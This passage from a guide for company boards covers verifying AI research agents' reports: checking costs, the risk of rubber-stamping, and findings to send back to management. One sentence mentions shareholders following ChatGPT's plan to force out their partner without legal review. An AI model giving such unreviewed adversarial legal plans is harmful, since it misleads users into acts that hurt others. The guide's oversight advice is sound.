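AICD, PwC and the auditing standards all call for a person to evaluate information before relying on it, and NACD wants boards to keep their independent judgment. But none of this guidance seems to be based on tests of whether boards that follow it catch more errors or make better decisions. Nobody has tested the eight-step procedure as a whole, though some evidence supports individual steps. A company could run a small trial by planting known errors in practice papers and comparing teams that use the procedure with teams that check as they normally do.

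### Does checking use up the time saved?

Checking every claim would probably take more time than the agent saves, since 120 claims at the earlier rate of 17 minutes each would take 34 hours. Checking the eight decisive claims takes a little over two hours, and a random sample of 13 takes just under four. With two more hours for the search for contrary evidence and the record, the total is about eight hours, half the 16-hour saving assumed earlier.

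For a large commitment, time saved is the wrong measure. Thirty-four hours of an analyst's time might cost €2,000, very little compared with a €3 million purchase. If a paper needs so much checking that the agent saves no time, the company can write it without the agent, or use the agent only to look for discrepancies and contrary evidence.

A more serious worry is that busy people will sign the record without doing the work. The requirement to copy out the supporting sentence helps, because a blank is easy to see. But someone could ask an AI tool to fill it in, which is one reason for internal audit to repeat some of the checks.

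### Findings a board should refuse to act on

Some findings should go back to management however persuasive the rest of the report is.

- A decisive claim whose source nobody has read. A paywalled source is acceptable if someone with access has read the passage.
- A figure that nobody can trace to whoever collected the data.
- A statement that there is "no evidence" of a problem, without a list of the searches that worked.
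- A forecast or valuation that the finance team can't reproduce from its inputs.
- A recommendation from an agent that somebody asked to build the case, unless the board has also seen the case against.
- A legal conclusion that no lawyer has reviewed. The shareholders who followed ChatGPT's plan to force out their partner were relying on one of these.
- An accusation against a named person that rests only on the agent's report.

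A board can decline to act on a finding without rejecting the proposal. If a deadline prevents it from waiting for the missing evidence, it can assume the claim is false and ask whether the decision would still make sense. For example, if the Polish court register were still down on the day the seller wanted an answer, the board could make the seller guarantee in the contract that there were no lawsuits, instead of relying on "no lawsuits found."
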